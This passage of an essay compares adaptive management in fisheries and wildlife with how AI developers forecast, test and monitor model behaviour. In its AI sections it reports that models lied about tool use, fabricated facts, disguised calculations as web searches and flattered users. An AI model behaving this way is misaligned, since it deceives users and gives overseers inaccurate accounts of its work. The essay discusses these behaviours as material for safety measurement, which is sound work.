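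For the 2025 season, survey crews counted ducks and ponds between March and June 2024, including ponds because mallards breed better in wet years. For each combination of mallard and pond numbers, a computer program finds the regulatory option that should give the largest total harvest over the long run, allowing for how this year's hunting affects later years. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reported 6.61 million mid-continent mallards and 5.16 million ponds, for which the program selected a liberal season in the Mississippi and Central flyways. Officials were then scheduled to meet in the autumn, take public comment for 30 days, and set final federal limits in spring 2025. Each state would choose its own season within those limits.

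The pandemic interrupted this cycle in 2020 and 2021, when crews could not complete the surveys and the Service used its models' predictions in place of the missing counts. The Service could still set a season with those predictions, but it could not use them to test the models that had produced them.

Under a simpler legal procedure adopted in August 2026, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service will authorize migratory game bird hunting through a memorandum instead of writing new federal regulations every year (*Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons*, 2026). The first memorandum covers three seasons, but the Service can update it early and has promised to keep making harvest decisions annually, so the learning cycle should continue.

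### What the duck programme learned

The programme learned slowly about the effect of hunting. Ten years after it began, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005* (2005) put the weight on additive deaths at 58 per cent, and the agency's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2006) gave the same figure. In the invented example, a single count was enough to produce a weight that high.

One likely reason is that the rules hardly changed. Every season from 2002 to 2006 was liberal, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2007) estimated that hunters took an average of 11.3 per cent of adult male mid-continent mallards. The Service allowed longer hunting dates in 2002, but this raised the share by only about 0.9 percentage points, and the uncertainty was nearly as large as the effect. The models' predictions differ most when hunting is much heavier or lighter than usual. Under steady rules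 they are similar, as are those of the two salmon curves at 1.6 million spawners.

In 2022 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service replaced the rival mallard models, which differed on whether hunting deaths are additive or compensatory, with a single model that estimates how far hunting lowers survival, using survey and banding data since 1974. A rough calculation from the Service's 2024 estimates suggests that hunting at the rate expected in a liberal season lowers the yearly survival of adult males from about 76 to 69 per cent. Survival would fall to about 66 per cent if hunting deaths were fully additive and stay at 76 if they were fully compensatory. The effect on these birds therefore seems to lie between the two original hypotheses, somewhat nearer the additive one.

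The Service still considers rival hypotheses after the change, since every possible strength of the hunting effect is now a hypothesis with its own probability. But the old models made it easier for hunters and officials to see which hypothesis the evidence favoured. Much of the information in the new estimate may also predate the programme. The original liberal, moderate and restrictive options copied the rules of 1979–1984, 1985–1987 and 1988–1993, so hunting pressure varied more in those years than in many later ones.

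The mid-continent mallard population has since fallen, from 11.9 million in 2016 to 6.6 million in 2024. HuntingLife, a hunting website, put the 2026 survey count at 5.9 million, 26 per cent below the long-term average. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* still expected another liberal season for 2027–28. Scientists quoted by the group, which conserves wetlands, blamed drought and lost habitat, and argued that water on the prairies matters far more than present hunting levels. They may well be right, but the recent decline is weak evidence for their view, because without a stricter season for comparison, nobody can tell how many more ducks there would have been with less hunting.

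### A doubtful objective

Managers can use Bayes' rule to learn which model predicts best, but not whether they are pursuing the right goal. The duck programme's basic goal was the largest sustainable long-term harvest. According to Johnson and Pine, managers came to see this as a poor stand-in for what people valued, which was hunters' participation and satisfaction. Hunters may enjoy a season in which they shoot few ducks, and may quit because of complicated rules even when ducks are plentiful.

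There were earlier signs that the goal was incomplete. In 2003 the councils that represent the states in each flyway asked the Service not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. Considering only total harvest would sometimes have meant closing the season to let the population recover, so the councils evidently cared about having a season every year. When the Service redefined the mallard population in 2008, it had to convert this threshold. Its first conversion, 5.25 million, made closed seasons 70 per cent more frequent in its simulations, so it chose 4.75 million, which kept the earlier policy's performance.

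The agenda in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group Report* (2022) included reconsidering duck harvest management and asking whether mallards were still a good guide to other ducks. That reconsideration was among the group's highest priorities in 2024. But after thirty years of updating, the rules for mallards still aimed at the largest long-run harvest.

### When history fits every model

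If two models give the same probability to everything that has happened, Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. This often happens when several possible causes changed at the same time, and statisticians call such causes confounded.

Walters gives the example of wading birds in the Florida Everglades, whose numbers had fallen greatly. Drainage and changes in water management could explain the decline, and modellers were building detailed simulations of the birds' response to water levels. Walters expected the simulations to fit the history, but at least two other explanations would fit as well. Better nesting sites along the Atlantic coast might have drawn the birds away, or changes in Florida Bay and nearby coastal wetlands might have harmed their breeding.

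The explanations have different implications for policy. If water management inside the Everglades caused the decline, restoring the old flows should help. If the birds left for better sites elsewhere, restored flows may bring few of them back, and if the cause lies near the coast, a plan that concentrates on the interior could fail to address it. Walters warns that people call a model "valid" when it fits the past, though models that fit equally well can make very different predictions about a new policy. A more detailed model of water and birds would not solve this problem, because it would still leave out what happened outside the area it covers.

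The survival at sea of salmon from British Columbia's hatcheries fell after the mid-1970s, while the hatcheries were releasing more fish and the ocean was changing. Supporters of the hatcheries blamed the ocean. Others suspected that the extra fish were competing for limited food, in which case releasing still more could also harm wild salmon. Walters points to proposals to vary the releases deliberately, which would separate the two causes.

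Past records can still rule out some explanations when they imply different timing. Walters and a colleague modelled the decline in young white sturgeon on the Kootenai River after Libby Dam was built. The decline should have begun many years earlier if caused by the loss of backwaters, or several years later if caused by the loss of nutrients. Reduced summer flows matched the actual timing. The finding could spare managers the cost of fertilizing the river or rebuilding backwaters to help the sturgeon.

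### The forecast trap

Learning can also do harm when it works quickly. In *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger (2022) simulated fisheries in which the model that made better forecasts led to worse results.

In the first simulation, a manager wants to protect cormorants and also to catch herring and striped bass. The cormorants count for half of the manager's score, and the herring and bass catches count for a quarter each. Cormorants and bass both eat herring. There are three competing species of herring, but the manager cannot count them and uses models that treat them as one species. Model A has roughly the right food web and accurately forecasts the numbers of bass and cormorants. Model B misrepresents the link between bass and herring, and forecasts too many bass and too few cormorants.

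The manager must choose fixed fishing levels at the start. The levels that look best under Model B achieve almost the maximum possible score, while those that look best under Model A achieve only 38 per cent of the maximum. Under Model A the animals decline steadily, as forecast, so the manager sees no reason to doubt the model.

Boettiger's second simulation, with one fish species and a new quota every year, makes the reason clearer. If future catches count as much as present ones, the best policy is roughly to hold the stock at the size where it grows fastest. A standard growth curve is g = r × x × (1 − x/K), where g is the stock's growth, x is its size, K is its size without fishing and r sets the speed of growth. Growth peaks at x = K/2 whatever the value of r. A manager who has K right but r badly wrong will therefore forecast next year's stock poorly but still aim for the right stock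 size.

Boettiger's Model 1 has this kind of error. It is far from the true growth curve but peaks at nearly the right stock size. Model 2 follows the true curve much more closely but peaks at too small a stock, so a manager who trusts it will overfish.

Boettiger then simulated a manager who started with 99 per cent confidence in Model 1 and updated it using Bayes' rule. After one round the manager was nearly certain of Model 2, and later counts kept supporting that model. Both the catch and the stock ended up lower than if the manager had ignored the evidence. Expanding the set to 42 models helped only a little.

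With two models, the paper gives the value achieved with learning as "−58%" of the value of using Model 1 alone, and with 42 models as −32 per cent. The wording is ambiguous, but these figures must be losses, since a series of catches cannot have a negative value. On that reading, the manager who learned got about 42 per cent of the value of using Model 1 alone when there were two models, and about 68 per cent when there were 42. This also agrees with Boettiger's remark that the results were slightly better with 42 models.

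The result proves that better forecasts do not guarantee better decisions, even with honest data and correct use of Bayes' rule. It doesn't show how often the trap occurs in real fisheries, as Boettiger acknowledges. The size of the loss also depends on the manager's initial beliefs. The manager who refused to learn was already 99 per cent sure of the model that happened to give the best policy. A manager who began equally sure of Model 2 would have lost almost nothing by learning.

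Information looked safer in Walters and Holling's round-number experiment because one of the two hypotheses had to be true. In Boettiger's simulations, the true model was never among the candidates. If it had been, it would have forecast at least as well as the others and also given the best policy. Boettiger therefore recommends considering a wider set of models, choosing policies that do tolerably well under many of them, and sometimes taking an action that is not optimal under any of them. A manager who has only Model 2 could cut the quota as an experiment, which would let the stock grow to a size where the model's errors are easier to see. Boettiger adds that such an experiment is not always worthwhile.

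### What AI developers predict

OpenAI's list of feared misuses for GPT-2 contained no numbers. By 2026 the company was forecasting how often a new model would misbehave, using a method called deployment simulation. It announced the method in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the technical account.

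The researchers start with recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply in place of the old one. Because the conversations come from ordinary use, the new model is much less likely to recognize them as a test. Another AI model checks the replies for known kinds of bad behaviour, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast. The researchers also search the replies for problems that nobody has listed. After the release, they run the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

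Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of behaviour. The table shows six of these, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
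| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI gives the median error across its forecasts as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. That is close enough for many purposes. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser while presenting this as a search. OpenAI forecast a large fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, and the observed rate was 21 times the forecast.

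The researchers compared their method with simpler ones, which is good practice and unusual in adaptive management. The simplest forecast was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it did no better overall (p = 0.66) on the score the researchers had chosen in advance, which gives common behaviours more weight. The simulation forecast lying about tools much better and fabricated facts much worse, and these two differences nearly cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

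OpenAI's announcement emphasizes the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4 there were 11, and the simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of them. This comparison favours the simulation, because choosing only behaviours that changed this much guarantees that the no-change forecast is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 on every one. Large changes are the ones a developer most needs to foresee, but nobody knows which behaviours will change that much until after the release.

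It is fairer to compare the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had previously caused trouble. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the existing tests in 7. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the tests in 16. The simulation also gave closer estimates of the rates for six of nine kinds of forbidden content in GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues do not treat the GPT-5.4 result as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the forecasts used for comparison after seeing the outcomes.

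The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They later improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the published forecasts without knowing the results, which protects against hindsight, but OpenAI did not have those forecasts when it decided to release the model.

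### How close this comes to testing rival hypotheses

Johnson and Pine observe that programmes described as adaptive management often lack formal hypotheses. OpenAI's researchers, in their work on deployment simulation, stated numerical predictions, fixed the scoring method and published a failure of their main hypothesis. They could also check their predictions within weeks, while a salmon manager waits four years for the offspring of one year's spawners.

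Their study, however, mostly compared ways of forecasting. The duck models were rival explanations, and each predicted the result of every set of hunting rules, so shifting the weight given to each model could change the choice of rules. OpenAI forecast the result of one action, releasing GPT-5.4 as it stood. From a forecast of 35 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, even if correct, the company would not learn why the model does it or which change would stop it.

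Williams and colleagues tested whether their forecasts went wrong because people talked to the new model differently or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions of real use. They had GPT-5.4 answer both old and new conversations in the same simulated setting, then compared its simulated answers to the new conversations with its behaviour in real use. The largest errors came mainly from the simulated setting. With a perfect copy of real conditions, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Walters could not run a similar test in the Everglades, because the possible causes had changed together and nobody could replay the past with only one of them changed.

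OpenAI could use the same advantage to test explanations of bad behaviour. Suppose one researcher thinks calculator hacking persists because training rewarded any use of the browser, and another blames the written instructions that accompany every conversation. New instructions should greatly reduce the behaviour if the second explanation is right, but change little if the first is. The company could replay the same conversations with both sets of instructions before release, then adjust how much weight it gives each explanation. The duck programme does something similar, but it has far less data and has to wait until spring for results.

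Simulation would work less well for rare or new dangers. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million, and old conversations may never trigger a danger that arises from a new ability. The main ChatGPT study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding product. In a separate test, the researchers forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave in internal deployment by replaying about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4 for coding. Another AI model imitated the software tools' replies so that the unreleased model could not damage real systems. A model asked to tell real sessions from imitated ones did no better than chance once the imitating model had enough information.

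An AI developer could fall into something like Boettiger's trap too. It could forecast every common kind of misbehaviour accurately and still make a bad release decision, if that decision depends mostly on a rare and severe failure. Choosing a forecasting method by its average score would not correct this, because the rare failure would barely affect the score.

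## Planned variation and controls

A forecast can be right without showing what caused the result. The effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Managers can't observe what would have happened, so they have to estimate it. Walters points out that even the simplest estimate is a kind of model. A manager who compares a river before and after a change assumes it would otherwise have stayed the same, while one who compares two rivers assumes both would otherwise have changed in the same way.

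Managers on the Columbia River in the Pacific Northwest let more water past the dams in spring so that young salmon would reach the sea faster and fewer would be eaten on the way. This cost more than $40 million a year in lost electricity, but the managers learned very little from it. Survival at sea, hatchery practices, habitat and other uses of the water were changing over the same years, and any of these could explain a rise or fall in salmon numbers. Walters thought the obvious alternative was to vary the spring flow deliberately, for instance by pairing one year of extra water with one ordinary year. This would have saved electricity and given clearer results.

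As Walters's objection to tinkering implies, such a plan needs a large contrast between the two flows, as well as repeated trials. If managers toss a coin to decide which year of each pair gets more water, the extra water has an even chance of going to the year with better ocean conditions. With five pairs, the chance that this happens in every pair is one in 32.

A control is a system that the experimenters leave alone while they change others. It shows the effect of weather and other shared influences. If there are many similar rivers, experimenters can also choose at random which ones to change, so that a river's history doesn't affect its treatment. Walters notes that managers can rarely do this. When they can't, he sees no general reason to trust a comparison with another river more than one with the same river's past.

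### When an experiment repays its cost

Runge (2011) argues that uncertainty matters in adaptive management if it affects which action managers prefer and can be reduced by monitoring. An example with invented numbers shows how both conditions determine what an experiment is worth.

Suppose a dam operator can keep a low release of water or switch permanently to a high one, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that more water means more fish. After allowing for lost power, switching gains $12 million if it does and loses $8 million if it doesn't. Switching now has an expected value of 0.3 × 12 − 0.7 × 8 = −$2 million, so the operator should keep the low release. An experiment that always gave the right answer would be worth 0.3 × 12 = $3.6 million, because the operator would switch only when switching pays.

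Real experiments can give the wrong answer. If this one is right 80 per cent of the time, the operator has a 24 per cent chance of switching correctly and a 14 per cent chance of switching by mistake. The information is then worth 0.24 × 12 − 0.14 × 8 = $1.76 million. The table shows the result for other levels of reliability and for an experiment that costs $1.5 million.

| Chance of a right answer | Value of the information ($ million) | Value after paying for the experiment ($ million) |
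|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −1.50 |
| 80% | 1.76 | 0.26 |
| 95% | 3.14 | 1.64 |
| 100% | 3.60 | 2.10 |

At 60 per cent reliability the information is worthless, since the operator should keep the low release even if the result favours the high one. Replication that raised the reliability from 80 to 95 per cent would be worth up to $1.38 million more. If the operator initially saw only a 10 per cent chance that more water means more fish, no result from an experiment with 80 per cent reliability would justify switching, so the experiment would not be worth running even for free.

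### The Bridge River experiment

Planners on the Bridge River, a tributary of the Fraser, made a similar calculation before an experiment that lasted 26 years. In the mid-twentieth century, engineers had dammed the river's canyon and diverted the water to generate power in a neighbouring valley. More than three kilometres of riverbed dried out, and the flow ten kilometres below the dam fell to about 1 per cent of its former level. After eight years of litigation and research, the power company BC Hydro agreed to release an average of 3 cubic metres of water per second.

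Biologists agreed that more water would cover more of the riverbed but disagreed about how this would affect young salmon and trout. Under the "high-good" hypothesis, the total weight of young fish would rise in proportion to the area under water. Under the "low-good" hypothesis, the water would become so much less suitable for them that the extra area would not make up for it.

*Using Expert Judgment and Stakeholder Values to Evaluate Adaptive Management Options* (Failing, Horn and Higgins, 2004) describes how the planners decided whether to test these ideas. They asked two biologists, one from the federal fisheries department and one from BC Hydro, to estimate the weight of young fish at several flows under each hypothesis. The biologists gave a range for each estimate. They also estimated the probability of each hypothesis and the chance that an experiment would identify the right one.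 They leaned towards the low-good hypothesis.

Without an experiment, a release of 1 cubic metre per second looked best. It was the cheapest option and had an estimated 90 per cent chance of producing between 500 and 1,200 kilograms of young fish. With an experiment, the range was 800 to 1,400 kilograms, because managers could choose the flow after seeing the results. The experiment was likely to cost about $800,000 a year more than keeping the release at 3 cubic metres per second. Some participants were surprised that its expected benefit was so small. Failing and colleagues think these participants had unconsciously assumed it was certain to give the right answer.

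The analysis also improved the design. Originally, a good result at 6 cubic metres per second would have led straight to a trial at 9, without testing the promising release of 1. The planners guaranteed a trial at 1 and postponed the trial at 9, which lowered the programme's expected cost from $4.9 million to $3.5 million, apparently per year. All the stakeholders then preferred the experiment to any fixed flow.

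The plan was for four-year trials at 0, 3, 1 and 6 cubic metres per second. As *Adaptive Management of Flows in a Regulated River* recounts, the actual sequence was different:

| Years | Average release (cubic metres per second) | June–July flow 10 km downstream (cubic metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 2000–2011 | 3 | 5.9 |
| 2012–2015 | 6 | 17.9 |
| 2016–2018 | About 20 | 74.6 |
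| 2019–2021 | 6 | 20.3 |

The trial at 3 lasted about eleven years, and the trial at 1 never took place. In 2016, problems with BC Hydro's storage and generating equipment forced it to release far more water than planned, and the researchers treated the release as an extra trial.

Every September, crews caught and weighed young fish at nearly 50 sites. The total weight was highest at the lowest release, 3 cubic metres per second, and fell as the flow increased. This fits the low-good hypothesis, although the decline was gentler than the experts had predicted. Total weight differed little between releases of 3 and 6 cubic metres per second. A clear effect appeared only in the years when an equipment problem caused very high flows, so most of the contrast the experiment needed was unplanned.

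The experiment was weaker as evidence of cause because it compared different periods on a single river. When the release returned to 6 in 2019, fish numbers did not recover to their earlier levels. The high flows may have left too few adult trout to breed, or changed the river in some lasting way. A shortage of breeding adults is unlikely to explain the coho salmon numbers, since more adults were spawning than during the high flows. Something unrelated to the dam could also have harmed the fish from about 2016, and records from a similar river without a change in flow would have helped rule that out.

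The researchers also adjusted the experiment as they learned. Young Chinook salmon had declined after the first release, perhaps because warmer water in autumn and winter made them emerge from the gravel too early. For the next trial, the researchers reduced the autumn and winter releases slightly, but the water cooled by only half a degree and Chinook numbers stayed low. The change was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the trials at 3 and 6 differed in the timing of the releases as well as the amount of water.

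It took twenty-six years to confirm what the experts already thought likely. That is a long time, but the first fifteen years added little cost. For the first four, BC Hydro had not yet begun releasing water, and for the next eleven it released the amount it had already agreed to. The extra cost was mainly for monitoring, though people may also have put off habitat improvements to avoid confusing the results.

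The experiment gave strong grounds for rejecting a permanent high release, which would have sacrificed electricity every year and probably produced fewer fish. Regulators had at first insisted on testing releases of 9 or more, and some people imagined that high flows would increase the fish tenfold. The experts' opinion alone was a less secure basis for the decision, because they were wrong about some details. They had expected higher flows to cool the water in summer and slow the fish's growth.

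The price of the monitoring seems fair, but the time was poorly used. Seven of the eleven years at a release of 3 were beyond the plan. A four-year trial at a release of 1 would have fitted into those seven years and used less water. As a result, the release that looked best in 2004 remains untested. The choice of a permanent flow was still open in 2022, and it may depend on other things people value about the river.

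The Bridge River experiment had unusual advantages that helped it finish. The river is fairly remote, so few other uses of the water limited the design. BC Hydro controlled the dam, and its large grid gave it flexibility. Its biologists had started monitoring before the first release, and a shared database kept the measurements consistent as staff and contractors changed. Local First Nations were not active in the programme at the start, but their later involvement was critical to keeping it going. The programme also depended on a few dedicated people who stayed with it, which is difficult for any agency to plan.

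### Opening closed reefs

Unlike the Bridge River, the Great Barrier Reef in Australia had many similar places to compare. Park managers had closed some reefs to fishing in the 1980s. A decade later, coral trout on many of these reefs were larger and more numerous than on open reefs nearby. But managers may have closed reefs that were already rich in fish or that few people used, and most of the closed reefs had not been surveyed beforehand.

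Mapstone, Davies and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Line Fishing on the Great Barrier Reef*, tested the closures by reversing some of them. They chose 24 reefs, six in each of four regions. In each region, four reefs had been closed for 10 to 12 years and two had always been open. Two of the closed reefs stayed closed as controls. The researchers opened the third for a year in 1997 and the fourth for a year in 1999, then closed them again. They also encouraged heavier fishing on one open reef in each of those years and then closed it for five years.

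Spreading the experiment over two rounds proved useful almost immediately. A tropical cyclone about 1,000 kilometres across arrived in March 1997, just as the first reefs opened, and a strong El Niño began at about the same time. Catch rates changed over a wide area. The experiment had control reefs that went through the same weather and a second round in a different year, which helped the researchers separate the effects of the weather from those of fishing. They could not have done this with a before-and-after study of one reef.

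Within a year, fishing reduced the coral trout on newly opened reefs to about the same level as on reefs that had been open all along. This is good evidence that the closures had protected the fish. The effect was strong in the two southern regions, weaker off Townsville and almost absent around Lizard Island in the north, where few boats came to fish. Mapstone and colleagues note that if they had studied only the Lizard Island reefs, they might have concluded that closures do not work.

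The experiment also mostly failed to increase fishing on reefs that were already open, because fishers had little reason to take part and the planners had dropped the idea of paying them. The researchers saw little immediate effect on the small fish that coral trout eat, but some of these fish live long enough that any response might take years to appear.

Some conservation groups opposed the experiment because it let people fish on protected reefs, and some fishers opposed it because it closed reefs they used. According to Walters, environmental groups wanted more closures and argued that computer models could show the effects of fishing. That argument was weak, since a main purpose of the experiment was to supply numbers those models needed. The objection to killing protected fish was more serious, although the experiment opened only eight protected reefs to fishing, for one year each.

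The organizers answered the opposition with a long consultation and won the support of fishing bodies and several conservation organizations. Australia's parliament had to amend the park's zoning plans before any closed reef could open. The first opening came nine years after the first research proposal. An international panel then reviewed the work and recommended that the second round go ahead.

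### A/B tests and staged releases

An AI developer can arrange a better-controlled comparison in a few days. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a changed one and compares the results. Both groups use the product at the same time, so news events and school holidays affect them equally. Random assignment also makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure.

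AI developers can collect far larger samples than ecologists can. Suppose the current model gives harmful advice in 10 of every 10,000 conversations and the changed model does so in 12. With 10,000 conversations on each, chance could easily hide the difference. With a million on each, the expected counts are 1,000 and 1,200, and the gap of 200 is more than four times its standard error of about 47. The test on the Fraser would need about nine years to detect a similar difference. Conversations by the same person tend to be alike, so the AI developer may need more data than this calculation suggests, but it can often collect that data within days.

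A well-run test can still measure the wrong thing, and a larger sample does not fix that. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users, although the people who tried it in A/B tests had seemed to like it.

A staged release has the same strengths only if the developer chooses at random who goes first. Suppose staff get a model in March, outside testers in April and the public in June. If misuse rises in June, the cause could be the new users or a trick that spread online in May. A developer could instead randomly divide 60 business customers into three groups and give each group access a month after the last. The groups still waiting would act as controls for those that already had the model. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, and the two rounds on the Great Barrier Reef used a similar idea.

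Limits on who gets access make a release safer but can also make it less informative. If a company gives a powerful model only to vetted security researchers and sees no attacks, it has learned little about what criminals would do with it. The Lizard Island reefs are a rough parallel, since researchers learn little about the effect of heavy fishing by opening a reef that hardly anyone visits. A company that widens access should therefore expect new kinds of use, even after a long quiet period with the first group.

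### What a small trial leaves out

Small trials posed a different problem in the Fraser River salmon fishery. In the 1970s Walters and Hilborn proposed reducing the catch along the whole river to see whether its sockeye would rebuild to much higher numbers. Biologists from the federal fisheries department suggested varying the number of spawners at one or a few sites, which would have disturbed the fishery much less.

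According to Walters, he and Hilborn thought the smaller test would be misleading. Many of the river's old spawning grounds were empty, and fish might spread to them only if numbers rose across the river. At a single crowded site, the extra fish might just compete with one another. The test could then make a larger run look useless, even though the same increase across the river would have filled empty grounds.

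Their evidence came from pink salmon, another species in the Fraser. A landslide early in the twentieth century had nearly wiped them out in the upper river. In the early 1950s, observers saw a few thousand spawning in one upriver tributary, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to the area. This made recolonization by sockeye plausible but could not show that sockeye would behave the same way. A pilot would still have been useful for learning about crowding at one site, as long as nobody applied the result to the whole river.

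The effects of AI can also change with scale. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and a new writing tool raises an applicant's chance from 10 to 20 per cent when few others use it. A trial with a few applicants would find a large benefit. If all 100 use the tool, there are still only ten jobs, and the average chance is 10 per cent again. Employers may also stop trusting written applications, which would leave everyone worse off than before.

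Let Y(a, s) be the average outcome for people with access a (1 if they have the model, 0 if they don't) when a share s of the population has it. A trial that gives 1 per cent of the population access measures Y(1, 0.01) − Y(0, 0.01), but a developer deciding on full release needs Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). The two can differ whenever one person's use affects somebody else. In a population of a billion, a 1 per cent trial includes ten million people, but even a sample that large would not remove the difference, because it does not come from chance.

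AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, pose the same problem. An agent that buys a product whenever its price drops may save its owner money, but if a million agents follow the same rule, they may all buy at once and push the price up. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this.

Unlike Walters and Hilborn, AI developers can run thousands of copies of an agent together in a simulated market before releasing any of them, and can repeat the run with different rules. The simulation could expose many failures cheaply. It would be less reliable for predicting how people, or agents built by other companies, would respond, because the developer has to guess at their behaviour.

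Another remedy is to give access to whole towns or companies at random, so that most of the people who affect one another are in the same group. But then the sample is perhaps a few dozen towns instead of millions of users, and the developer loses much of its statistical advantage over a fisheries manager. Some effects would also spread between groups, since people in one town can send AI-written messages to people in another.

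Short trials miss slow effects. A two-week test may show that students finish their essays faster with a model, but not whether they write worse without it two years later. A developer could keep a randomly chosen group on an older version for longer, but that would work less well once people in the group could get something similar to the newer version from a competitor.

### Comparing one model with the next

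Developers who judge safety from a series of releases have much the same problem as the managers of the Columbia River. A new model may differ from the previous one in its training data, safety training, tools and written instructions, and its users may have changed too. If harmful replies become rarer after its release, the developer cannot tell from that alone whether a new safeguard was responsible. An A/B test between the old and new models removes the effect of changes in the outside world, but still measures the combined effect of all the differences between the models.

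A developer can separate the effects of two safeguards by testing every combination of them, which statisticians call a factorial design. In an invented example, a model with neither safeguard gives 40 harmful replies per 100,000. It gives 20 with new safety training alone, 20 with a new filter alone, and 18 with both. If each safeguard halved the harm independently of the other, the figure with both would be 10. The result suggests that they mostly stop the same replies, so the developer should look for a different kind of second safeguard. Comparing only the old model with a new one that had both safeguards would show the fall from 40 to 18 but not this overlap. The developer can run all four versions in a deployment simulation, so no user has to receive the harmful replies.

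Filters and written instructions are cheap to vary in this way. Changes to the main training run are much more expensive, and few developers would train a leading model several times just to learn what each change does. They can try the changes on smaller models first, but Walters and Hilborn's objection to the Fraser pilot applies again, because a small model may lack the abilities that the safeguard is meant to control.

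## Monitoring after the action

A well-designed test is wasted if the measurements stop too early or miss the effect. Ecologists can rarely afford to monitor as much or as long as their designs require. AI developers can record nearly everything their models write, but they must still choose which records to read and what to look for.

### Slow answers and short budgets

According to Walters, fish and other vertebrates usually take at least a decade or two to respond fully to a change in management. Most of the information from monitoring therefore goes to the successors of the people who paid for it. Economists discount such distant benefits. At 3 per cent a year, $1 million in twenty years is worth about $550,000 today, and at 7 per cent about $260,000. Walters noted that few management experiments look worthwhile at the discount rates planners usually apply, 3 per cent or higher.

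Suppose protecting a stretch of river makes its fish increase by 3 per cent a year, while the yearly counts vary by about 30 per cent for unrelated reasons. After five counts, the standard error of the estimated trend is about 9.5 percentage points a year, roughly three times the trend. A five-year grant would run out before researchers could tell recovery from decline. They would need about 22 yearly counts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Counting at four times as many sites would reduce this to about 14, but only if the sites fluctuated independently, and a drought would affect them all.

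Monitoring more sites also costs more. Managers who want to protect a whole ecosystem have to follow many species besides the one people catch. Walters wrote that physical and chemical measurements are usually fairly cheap, but trends in rare species can be very expensive to track. Agencies generally responded by shrinking the experiment, but he would have preferred them to find cheaper ways of counting. In British Columbia, researchers paid the owners of fishing lodges to record catches and fish sizes on more than a dozen lakes, and planners on the Great Barrier Reef considered paying sport divers for each count. Local counters need training and checking, though, and some may have reasons to report false numbers.

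A baseline is a measurement of conditions before the action, so no amount of later funding can produce one. According to *Grasping at water*, many freshwater ecosystems have no inventory of their species, especially in Africa, South America and the tropics. Rivers that dry up for part of the year are the world's most widespread kind of flowing water, yet scientists have studied their wildlife very little. If a manager changes the flow of such a river without a baseline and then finds twelve species of fish, nobody can tell whether there were more or fewer before.

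Marine reserves need baselines too, since planners may have chosen sites that were already rich in fish. In his comment for Sustainable Fisheries UW, Walters faulted California for showing little commitment to monitoring its reserves. But the state did pay for baseline surveys as the reserves opened, and in 2023 it published a review of their first decade. Ten years is only the lower end of the time Walters thought vertebrates need to respond, however.

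### The 23,000 salmon projects

Ecologists sometimes cite one review as proof that monitoring is poor. *Integrated Ecosystem Assessments* (Levin, Fogarty and colleagues, 2009) describes it as a review of 23,000 projects to restore salmon habitat, more than a third of which had too little monitoring to show whether they had worked.

That share actually comes from 47 interviews. Rumps, Katz and colleagues (2007), in *Stream Restoration in the Pacific Northwest*, interviewed contacts for a small selection of the 23,000 projects in a database. About 16 of the 47 projects lacked sufficient monitoring. Even if the selection was random, the true share across the region could be from roughly 20 to 50 per cent. Levin and colleagues also wrote that fewer than half the projects had clear criteria for success, but Rumps and colleagues reported that 43 per cent of the people they interviewed had no criteria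 or knew of none, which leaves 57 per cent who had some.

Seventy per cent of the 47 people interviewed called their project a success, but 43 per cent knew of no success criteria. At least six must therefore have reported success without knowing of any criteria for it. Two thirds expected their project to need continuing maintenance, but only 43 per cent had money for it.

*Freshwater Habitat Restoration Actions in the Pacific Northwest* (Katz, Barnas and colleagues, 2007) describes the full database of 23,123 project records, of which only 1,569, or just under 7 per cent, mentioned any monitoring. This share is probably too low, because Katz and colleagues had not originally asked for the information, and two agencies that supplied 44 per cent of the records do not record monitoring at all. Without those agencies, the share would be about 12 per cent. Even where monitoring was recorded,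 it almost always checked only that the work had gone ahead as planned, for example with before-and-after photographs, which cannot show whether fish use a new fish ladder.

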